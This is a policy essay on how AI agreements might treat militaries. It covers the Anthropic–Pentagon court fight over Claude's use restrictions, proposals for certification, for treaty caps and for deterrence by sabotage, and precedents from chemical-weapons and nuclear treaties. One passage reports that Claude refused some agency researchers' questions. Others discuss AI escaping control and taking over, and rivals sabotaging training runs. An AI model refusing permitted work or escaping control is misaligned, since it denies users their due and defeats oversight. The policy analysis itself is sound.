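The Pentagon began using a government version of Claude in March 2025, under terms that restricted some uses. In July it gave Anthropic a $200 million contract, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A dispute began that September, when they negotiated over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for all lawful uses.

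Anthropic said in a later court filing that it had agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that operational decisions belonged to the military but that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

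The Pentagon thought the law should set the limits and contractors should not add to them. Thayer (2026) defends this position for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor that supplies something essential while reserving control over lawful military uses. An officer who has built an operation around a model needs to know that the model will work throughout.

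On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require every AI vendor to accept "any lawful use". Talks with Anthropic collapsed in late February, just before the war with Iran. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three measures that Trump and Hegseth took on 27 February and 3 March. They ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products, barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work, and designated it a "supply chain risk" to national security. The government had traditionally reserved that label for foreign adversaries.

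Hegseth based the designation on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also held that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under one of the two laws, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary".

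The government's evidence was weak. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that the government justified its three measures with a four-page memo written after two of them. The memo assumed that Anthropic could secretly access its models after delivery, a claim the government later abandoned. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin also found it contradictory that Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force the company to supply its technology days before declaring it a risk.

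The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

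The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that the manipulation need not be malicious. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms of use. The majority found that Hegseth had reacted to the failed contract talks, not to Anthropic's public statements. It also treated his failure to follow the required procedure as harmless. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought that this law required malice too.

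Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet. Until it does, Lin's injunction blocks one designation while the other remains in force.

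### Suppliers as a check

Trump responded to the contract dispute partly through contract rules. While the cases were pending, NSPM-11 introduced its contract-termination rule and its bar on suppliers' power to disable military AI. Even winning completely in court would give Anthropic little protection against these rules. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that Lin's order leaves the government free to give its business to someone else.

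The refusal, then, did little to stop the military. The Pentagon soon had other suppliers for its classified networks. It also went on using Claude after declaring it a risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Another supplier with similar doubts can now see that it might lose business by voicing them.

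The public learned more from the refusal, which revealed that the Pentagon wanted no contractual limits on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance beyond those already in law. Two courts then examined the government's reasons in published opinions. Liang links the recent burst of Senate bills to growing unease over the administration's changes to Pentagon policy on AI, including the "any lawful use" order. No Chinese company is publicly known to have contested military demands in this way.

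Suppliers are an odd kind of democratic check, since nobody elects them and they have their own commercial interests. They can also object only to uses they know about. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) that NSPM-11 settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do, which he thinks Congress should decide. Anthropic's two limits would be stronger as a statute, because the government could not remove them by changing suppliers.

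The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that civilian regulation also reaches militaries through the commercial products they buy. If the AI Act requires a developer to manage the risks of a general-purpose model before selling it in Europe, a defence ministry that buys the same model benefits from that work. The developer is unlikely to train a second large model just to avoid the requirement. Civilian rules can therefore improve military AI despite the exemption, though they can also delay it or make it more expensive.

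This effect is strongest for the underlying model and weakest for how an army uses it. No civilian safety test shows whether a targeting tool can tell a school from a barracks. A ministry can also remove the developer's safeguards, order a special version or train its own model. The effect also occurs outside democracies, since Chinese military researchers who use a DeepSeek model get the results of whatever Chinese regulators required of the company.

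### What a foreign government could rely on

American observers disagree about how much NSPM-11 changed. EPIC objects that its privacy language overlooks non-citizens in the United States, whom the Constitution also protects. Nguyen believes the memorandum combines speed with safeguards. Horowitz sees more continuity than change and approves of making commanders answerable for the AI they use. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry the policy out, since it has spent eighteen months acting as if executive power had no limits. Chinese officials will have the same doubt if a former Pentagon official like Horowitz does.

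One person can undo many of the American checks. A president rescinded NSM-25 in a day. The defense secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review it requires. The Joint Staff changed its targeting doctrine without an announcement, and a presidential memorandum made it riskier for suppliers to refuse. The executive cannot cancel court judgments, GAO audits or the laws on notifying Congress on its own. But these mostly expose or delay what the executive does, and Congress may keep what it learns secret.

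European checks are harder to remove, because many are based on acts of parliament and no government can dismiss a case at the European Court of Human Rights. But they were designed mainly to protect people from surveillance, so they give a foreign government less assurance about weapons or the training of large models.

Openness may also make a country look less restrained than it really is compared with a more secretive rival. Chinese analysts can read that Washington is loosening its rules, that its auditors found gaps and that its military foresees fully autonomous systems, while the PLA could be moving in the same direction faster without anyone abroad knowing. Critics in the United States could still use the same information to change US policy, as the Senate committee is trying to do.

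In the bargaining condition described earlier, these checks raise *p*, China's estimate of the chance that the United States would comply, but by different amounts for different promises. If the Senate's ban on nuclear launch decisions by AI became law, a matching promise to Beijing would be more credible, because no president could lift the ban alone. A promise to limit the training of secret models would gain very little. The directive covers weapons, the GAO looked at a sample of Pentagon projects, and a court can act only if someone brings a case. If an intelligence agency trained a large model in a classified facility, none of these checks would necessarily reveal it.

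## Three ways to treat militaries in an AI agreement

The drafters of any AI agreement have to decide how to treat models that intelligence agencies train in classified facilities. They could ignore those models and regulate only companies, or write limits that also apply to militaries and intelligence agencies. They could also assume that no government will let a treaty restrain its military, and rely on rivals' threats to sabotage dangerous projects. Researchers have published a detailed proposal for each approach.

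### Certifying the civilian industry

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and check whether each country enforces them. It would certify countries, not companies. To earn a certificate, a country might have to license the development of large models, the companies that train them and the data centres they use. As examples of where licensing could start, they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP for a model and 1,000 specialised chips for a data centre. (FLOP, or floating-point operations, are the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and researchers use them to measure the size of a training run.)

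Each country's regulator would inspect domestic laboratories, and the international body would audit the regulator. An American company would not have to show foreign inspectors how it trains its models, which makes the scheme easier for the US government to accept. Countries without a capable regulator could ask the international body to monitor their companies.

Certified countries would enforce the agreement through trade. They would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries and could also refuse to sell them chips. If a country let its companies skip the required tests, its software firms would lose their customers in certified markets, and its laboratories could lose their supply of chips. In a stricter version, a country would have to enact these trade rules to be certified. Governments often fail to punish treaty violations because each would rather leave it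 to others. Here domestic law would already require the punishment, so a government would have to take deliberate steps to avoid imposing it.

The arrangement comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits national aviation authorities, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if their national authority falls short. Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which does similar work on money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, though they concede the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

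The scheme leaves out AI "built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes", such as military and intelligence work. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that militaries control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities and can compete more fiercely than companies do, but they give three reasons for starting with companies. First, companies did most of the advanced work. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with the government's $3 billion. Second, governments were already drafting civilian rules, so an international version seemed within reach. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, so they did not want rules for companies to wait for it. They would pursue military limits in parallel, and they hope that monitoring methods tested on companies could later work for militaries. A summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International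 Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, adds only that military systems will probably need a distinct approach.

Industry still spends far more on AI than the US government does. GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster* quotes Brandon Williams, who runs the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, calling all US government spending on AI "a rounding error" beside industry's. But current spending only shows where developers build models when there is no cap. If an agreement capped only companies, developers might build them elsewhere.

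Trade penalties would also do little to restrain a secret military program, because it exports nothing. Losing access to foreign chips could hurt the program, but a country with well-regulated companies would keep its certificate, and therefore its access to chips, regardless of how its military used them.

The definition of civilian AI is also unclear in borderline cases. Trager and colleagues define it in one place by who builds the AI and in another by how people use it. A commercial model that an army uses to plan operations would be civilian under the first definition but military under the second.

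Newer American proposals also start with companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes 23 measures to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. The first group includes having frontier AI companies and industry bodies publish relevant information. The White House accord of September 2026 also consists of promises by companies. One of the institute's criteria is that a policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. A cap with a military exemption could fail to meet that criterion if one government used the exemption much more than the other.

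### Covering every developer

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity if anyone builds it before learning how to control it. On that view, the danger is the same whether a company or an army builds it.

Article IV forbids each party to conduct training runs above certain thresholds, and to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. The ban on conducting them covers the state's own laboratories, including military ones. The draft sets these limits:

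| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The ban starts at the same amount of training compute that Trager and colleagues suggest for licensing. This is a strict limit, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much to train its V3 model. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. A developer with only 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the limit.

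Under the draft agreement, a defence ministry would have to change how it works. For example, to train a medium-sized model to read satellite images, the Pentagon would have to report the run beforehand, give the agreement's technical staff supervised access to the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country could refuse. To protect classified data, the draft restricts and logs access and bars inspectors from taking any data away.

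Article VII allows different inspections at facilities that are sensitive for national security. Foreign inspectors might get less physical access there and rely more on automated checks, but the limits on training would stay the same. A military could not excuse a breach by saying that its purpose was modest, because Article II presumes that any unauthorised work beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence.

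Some military uses could continue under the draft. Countries could keep running existing models on monitored chips, presumably including their armies' models. The technical body could also authorise exceptions to the ban. None of the draft's examples (safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology) is military, but the director could add other activities that he or she considered safe. Washington or Beijing could veto any of these. A narrow system for finding landmines might get permission if neither government objected.

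MIRI wants a halt to cover everyone, mainly because it thinks a partial halt would not last. Its researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They doubt that any large secret state-run AI facilities existed in 2025, but think governments may build some as they recognise the stakes. They want inspections to assure each party that the others have no secret project, which would be impossible if the agreement allowed secret military projects.

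They also admit that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could expose secrets, and that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree. They therefore suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide limit on training before their draft.

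### Relying on deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang expect a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI capabilities, such as hacking, to fail because militaries want those capabilities. Even if governments signed a treaty, each would fear that the others were working in secret and would secretly continue its own work. They argue that, without a threat of force, states will break their promises.

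They rely instead on "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a counterpart to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to building AI that could dominate the world or escape control, its rivals would fear for their survival and disable the project. They might begin by spying, then secretly tamper with the training process, then use computer viruses to attack the data centre's cooling or power supply. They would resort to missiles only later. A government that expected this response would have reason not to start such a project.

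Deterrence avoids the problem of exemptions because it does not depend on a military's consent. A rival would attack a project because of what it might produce, whether the military or a company ran it. Governments would not need to define civilian AI or spend years negotiating. Projects would also be hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

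Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to keep their own risk of losing control of AI very small. They propose a limit similar to the one the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, when he would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. They recommend building data centres far from cities and making clear which actions would provoke which response. But they do not want armies to do without AI, and call AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential to military strength.

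Hendrycks and colleagues also leave room for agreements. Governments could formally promise not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to limit missile defences. The threat of sabotage could also help a state demand inspections, since a rival with an ordinary commercial data centre would want to prove it. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was building a dangerous model. Like MIRI, Hendrycks and colleagues want verification, but MIRI would make it part of a treaty, while they expect the threat of sabotage to come first.

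*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could slow both sides but doubts that it could halt progress permanently. It treats escalation as the more serious problem. If developers learned to protect their projects from hacking and sabotage, missile attacks would be the only remaining threat, and a false alarm could start a war.

Deterring a project by threatening sabotage also depends on finding it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a single undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A military laboratory that bans phones and keeps its computers off the internet would be much harder to spy on. The threat of sabotage, like the trade penalties, is therefore probably weakest against secret military programs.

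### An illustration of leakage

How much a military exemption weakens a training cap depends mostly on how much compute the government can move into the exempt program. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's largest training run would use 50 units of compute without a limit, and that an agreement sets a cap of 5. If the cap covers everyone, the largest run shrinks by 90 per cent. If the military is exempt and holds 10 units, it can train a 10-unit model, so the reduction is 80 per cent, which a negotiator might accept. But if the government can move 30 more units to the military, the largest run is 40 units and the reduction is only 20 per cent.

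The table adds two other cases and an estimate of how long each reduction would last. MIRI's researchers cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that trend continued, a run of *L* units would match today's 50-unit run after log(50/*L*) ÷ log 3 years. A cap might slow the trend, so these times are probably underestimates.

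| Arrangement | Largest run | Reduction | Time until it matches today's 50-unit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap covers everyone | 5 | 90% | 25 months |
| Military holds 10 and adds nothing | 10 | 80% | 18 months |
| Military holds 20 and adds nothing | 20 | 60% | 10 months |
| Military holds 2 and adds 30 | 32 | 36% | 5 months |
| Military holds 10 and adds 30 | 40 | 20% | 2 months |

A military that starts with 2 units but can draw on 30 more weakens the cap more than one that starts with 20 and can't add any. A military's size at signing therefore matters less than how easily compute, staff and models can move into it. Even the cap that covers everyone gains only about two years, which is one reason MIRI's draft also restricts research and allows for lower thresholds later.

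Compute may be the easiest of the three to redirect, because the chips can stay where they are. A ministry could rent a company's data centre or order the company to build a model for the intelligence services. The cap would make this easier by leaving some companies with more computing capacity than they could use for permitted training. But many would use the spare capacity to run existing models for customers, and the ministry would have to outbid those customers.

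Engineers who wanted to work on the most advanced models could legally do so only for the military. Security clearances would slow their move to the military, especially in the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a large share of the leading researchers in a government-led American superintelligence project would have to be Chinese nationals. Models are the easiest to transfer because they are files. The military could copy a company's 5-unit model and continue training it. China's military-civil fusion policy is meant to ease such transfers.

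An agreement could limit leakage by freezing the exempt program at its current size. In the example, if the military kept its 10 units but could not add any, the reduction would stay at 80 per cent. Trager and colleagues suggest a registry of who owns AI chips, and think it might later help to govern non-civilian AI. But to enforce the freeze, someone would have to count the military's chips and check for rented ones, so the exemption would no longer be complete.

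### How suspicion changes the incentives

A government may move compute to its military merely because it suspects its rival is doing so. Suppose two governments sign a cap that exempts their militaries, and each must decide whether to move the 30 units of compute to its military. Each gains 4 invented units of security if neither moves them. If only one does, the other loses 8, and if both do, each loses 3.

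The result depends on how much a government gains by moving compute when its rival does not. A government that mainly fears losing control of AI might gain 2, less than the 4 it gets from mutual restraint. Let *q* be its estimate of the chance that the rival is moving compute. Restraint is worth 4(1 − *q*) − 8*q*, and moving compute is worth 2(1 − *q*) − 3*q*. Restraint is better only while *q* is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent, so even a government that prefers mutual restraint will abandon it on a fairly modest suspicion.

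A government that mainly wants an advantage might gain 5 by moving alone. It does better by moving whether or not its rival does, so reassurance won't change its mind. Much of the disagreement between MIRI and Hendrycks and colleagues is about which kind of government to expect. MIRI's researchers think leaders would want to stop together if they understood the danger, while Hendrycks and colleagues think militaries want the dangerous capabilities for themselves.

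If the cap covered militaries as well, moving compute would break the agreement. Suppose a government expected to lose 3 units on average from doing so, through detection and punishment. The fearful government would then hold back until its suspicion reached about 71 per cent, and even the ambitious one would hold back until 50 per cent. This works only if other governments have a real chance of detecting a breach, since otherwise the ban adds almost no expected penalty.

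An exemption also makes suspicion harder to dispel. If an American satellite photographed a large new data centre on a PLA base, Washington could demand an explanation under a cap that covered militaries. If the agreement exempted militaries, the data centre would not violate it and Beijing would not have to explain. Published rules would do little to resolve the suspicion. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) omits defence and national security, where governments often use unpublished rules whose "absence from the public record cannot be distinguished from non-existence".

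Under deterrence, a government might attack a data centre that it suspects of housing a secret project. If the suspicion is wrong, the attack may destroy a facility used for weather forecasting. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency partly to avoid such mistakes, so their approach also requires rivals to share some information about their facilities.

### The assumptions behind the designs

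The civilian scheme works best if civilian and military AI are easy to separate, or if militaries buy most of their models from regulated companies. The Pentagon already relies on commercial models such as Claude. But a strict cap on companies would give the military a reason to train its own models instead of buying them. NSPM-11 lets US agencies develop their own models when commercial ones are unsuitable.

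The designs also rest on different readings of history. Trager and colleagues emphasise how often arms control fails. MIRI's researchers cite treaties that directly limited armed forces, such as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships. They caution that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to a measure, not that the measure will work. Hendrycks and colleagues expect restraint to last only if force backs it. The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties provide some evidence for each view.

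The three proposals also differ on verification. MIRI's researchers believe intelligence services could probably find any site with about 10,000 H100-equivalent chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. Hendrycks and colleagues think the lack of verification would make a moratorium useless today, though they hope for better tools. Trager and colleagues rely on national regulators, which would be a poor check on a military because the government would be inspecting itself.

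The harm from an exemption also depends on whose behaviour the agreement is meant to change. A rule on how soldiers use AI is pointless if it exempts the military. But other rules limit what the public can do with AI. A rule that commercial models must refuse to help users make a deadly virus would work nearly as well with a military exemption, because armies do not offer their models to the public. The main danger would be someone stealing a military model. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival powers to cooperate on limits like this, since none of them wants terrorists to have such help.

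A development cap meant to prevent loss of control is different, because a model could escape from a military laboratory as well as from a company. In the leakage example, an exempt 40-unit military model could pose most of the risk of the 50-unit commercial model that the cap was supposed to prevent.

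## How earlier treaties handled military secrets and exceptions

Armed forces can object to an AI agreement because it would restrict what they build, or because foreign inspectors would see their secrets. A treaty can address the first objection by exempting the military from the obligation itself, which lets it do what everyone else has promised not to do. Exempting the military only from inspection addresses the second objection and keeps the military bound by the obligation, but makes a breach harder to detect.

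Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, titled "Security Exceptions", covers both secrets and exceptions. A party may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. It may also take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests in matters such as the arms trade, so a government could block imports it had promised to admit.

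In the earlier example of two governments tempted to move compute to their militaries, an exception to inspection could weaken the cap much less than exempting militaries would. If the cap exempted militaries, the more fearful government held back until its suspicion of the other reached about 29 per cent. If the cap covered them and a breach carried an expected loss of 3 units, it held back until its suspicion reached 71 per cent. Suppose those 3 units came from a penalty of 6 and a 50 per cent chance of detection. If an exception to inspection cut that chance to 30 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 1.8 units, and the government would hold back until about 54 per cent.

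### A ban that covers armies

The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, in force since 1997, applies directly to armed forces. Each party promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, or to make military preparations to use them. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, the convention had 193 parties in December 2025. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, finished eliminating all declared stockpiles in 2023.

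Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. The drafters could not ban toxic chemicals outright because factories and hospitals need many of them. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on the chemical's toxicity. An army may therefore use a poisonous rocket fuel to launch a missile but may not put it in a warhead to poison people. For the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, an annex also limits each party to a total of one tonne for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes.

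The EU's AI Act exempts a system because its purpose is military, whatever the specific use. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a narrower exemption, which covers only military uses of toxic chemicals that don't rely on their toxicity as a method of warfare.

Even this narrow exception makes violations harder to verify. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but Article I forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. A government can therefore hold large stocks legally and then send some to the front. Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, accuses Russia of using riot-control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. It cites a Ukrainian investigation whose methodology, it says, met the OPCW's standards. Russia denies using chemical weapons. Counting canisters in a police depot could not have settled the dispute, because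 the canisters are legal until soldiers use them in warfare.

### Challenge inspections

OPCW inspectors routinely visit sites that governments have declared. Any party can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another country, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes that the site can be undeclared. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention does not exempt military bases or let the host refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of a few dozen governments, can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

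The United States had pressed for such inspections since 1984, when Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva. After the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, American agencies had to think harder about letting foreigners into their own secret sites. Britain held practice inspections at its military bases to find out what inspectors would learn. The negotiators eventually settled on managed access, which sets agreed limits on an inspection so that the host can protect unrelated secrets.

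The rules are in Part X of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* confirms that the annexes are as binding as the articles.

Suppose Sweden suspected that a bunker on another country's air base contained nerve agent. The host would learn the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors landed. No inspector could come from Sweden or the host country, although Sweden could send an observer if the host agreed. The host could propose a wider perimeter than Sweden requested, and the two sides could spend up to 72 hours at the site negotiating the boundary. Meanwhile, the inspectors would watch the exits, photograph traffic and have a limited right to inspect departing vehicles. The host would have to give some access inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of the inspectors' landing.

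Before the inspectors entered, the host could remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It could limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so that the results would not reveal the recipe of a secret fuel. It could also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of searching them all. If it covered a missile in the bunker, it would still have to make "every reasonable effort" to show that the missile was not a chemical weapon, perhaps by lifting part of the cover.

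Paragraph 41 lets the host take the measures necessary to protect national security, but forbids it to use that right to conceal a breach. "Reasonable effort" leaves room for obstruction, since a host might show inspectors too little for them to reach a conclusion. But the inspectors' report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, so other governments would find out about any obstruction.

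### The American power to refuse

Congress gave the president a much broader power in the 1998 law that implements the convention in the United States. Under section 6727 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, the president "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests.

The convention gives governments no matching right to refuse an inspection. Managed access lets a government cover a machine or limit where inspectors go, but under Article IX each party "shall permit" a challenge inspection. A president who used section 6727 to refuse one outright would therefore put the United States in breach, and under the principle in Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, domestic law would not excuse it. A court could read the section's opening words, "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons",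 as a limit on the president's power, but a foreign government would be unwise to count on that.

The law's warrant requirement is easier to reconcile with the convention. Without consent to a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. Part X requires parties to allow the greatest access they can, taking into account their constitutional rules on searches. Still, a foreign government's suspicion might not convince an American judge that there is probable cause. The president can also object to individual inspectors, for instance because they would pose a risk to the country's security or "economic well-being", and the U.S. Code bars courts from reviewing the objection.

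Section 6727 is an exception only to inspection, so an American nerve-agent factory would still be illegal. But it covers any facility and depends on the judgment of the president alone, who leads the government suspected of a violation. If a president used it routinely, other countries would have to rely on spies, leaks and the American checks described earlier.

### Why governments have not used challenge inspections

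Nobody knows how well managed access would work at a site suspected of hiding chemical weapons. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no party had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. There seems to be no public report of one since that update. Inspectors train for them, but governments have preferred to arrange other kinds of missions case by case.

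States have suspected chemical weapons violations. In April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and questions its choice of one target.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons program, which was apparently gone by 2016. The OPCW doubted for years that the declaration was complete. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, inspectors and the new authorities found large quantities of undeclared weapons. In August 2025, the old regime's chemical weapons experts told the OPCW about undeclared items at one location, and a team visited after security improved in January 2026 (OPCW, 2026). By October 2026 Syria had destroyed 42 munitions,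 according to Britain's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

Assad's army violated the Chemical Weapons Convention. Because the convention covered the military, the weapons remained illegal for as long as they existed, and Syria's new government had a duty to report and destroy them. If the convention had exempted the military, Assad's experts would have had no breach to reveal.

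Governments have also been cautious with Russia. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain chose a milder procedure, a formal request for clarification under Article IX. Russia answered eight days later, and France was still corresponding about the matter in May, as the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records. By November, Britain wanted the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine as the next step.

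The convention's rules may explain some of the reluctance. After each challenge inspection, the Executive Council considers whether the requesting country abused its right to ask for one, and it can discuss making that country pay for the inspection. A country that accuses a rival and finds nothing would be embarrassed, and the rival could demand an inspection in return.

A government can weaken inspections everywhere without invoking any exception, simply by not paying its share. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* reported in November 2026 that the OPCW lacked a quarter of its $91 million annual budget. By October, the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution. The director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff the organisation would pause operations in December.

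### Uranium for submarines

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that no one diverts uranium or plutonium to bombs. But the treaty does not forbid every military use of nuclear energy, and these countries may power submarines with reactors.

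Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, is headed "Non-application of safeguards to nuclear material to be used in non-peaceful activities". It lets a country withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for military uses such as submarine fuel. The country must tell the IAEA and promise that the material will not go into nuclear explosives. The two then agree on when safeguards will stop and resume. The country must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, but it need not disclose classified details of the submarine.

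According to a guide to naval reactors by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023), the IAEA's director general had suggested that the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, should have to approve such withdrawals. The clause as adopted requires only the agreement of "the Agency", which leaves room for argument about how much say other governments have.

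Paragraph 14 exempts the withdrawn uranium from inspection, but the ban on bombs still applies to it. This exception is much larger than managed access. Under managed access, a chemical inspector sees the covered missile and can ask for proof that it is harmless, while an IAEA inspector may not see the uranium at all until it returns to peaceful use.

No country had used the clause before Australia agreed in 2021 to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. Critics quoted in a document that the IAEA circulated in 2025 object to transferring a large amount of weapons-grade uranium, outside safeguards, to a country without nuclear weapons. They argue that the transfer raises serious doubts about how to interpret the clause and could damage the whole safeguards system. China's government has made similar complaints.

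Australia says that it will receive the fuel inside sealed reactors that never need refuelling, and that it will not enrich or reprocess uranium. Removing the fuel would disable an expensive submarine, and Australia lacks the facilities to make a bomb from it. These are good reasons to trust Australia, but Paragraph 14 is equally available to countries with less reassuring programs. Iran, which enriches uranium itself, told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to build naval reactors.

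### Why other countries accepted the American exemption

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States keep its nuclear weapons and does not require it to accept safeguards. In 1967, during the treaty negotiations, Japan and the European Community's non-nuclear states objected to this inequality. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, traces the American safeguards agreement to their objections. These countries worried that their civilian nuclear industries would bear the cost of inspections and might lose commercial secrets, while American competitors escaped both. President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear facilities too, except those with direct national-security significance.

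The American Additional Protocol, which took effect in 2009, requires the United States to declare more and gives the IAEA wider access. According to the government's article-by-article analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the protocol also has a "National Security Exclusion", which lets the United States not apply it where doing so would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national-security significance, or to related locations and information.

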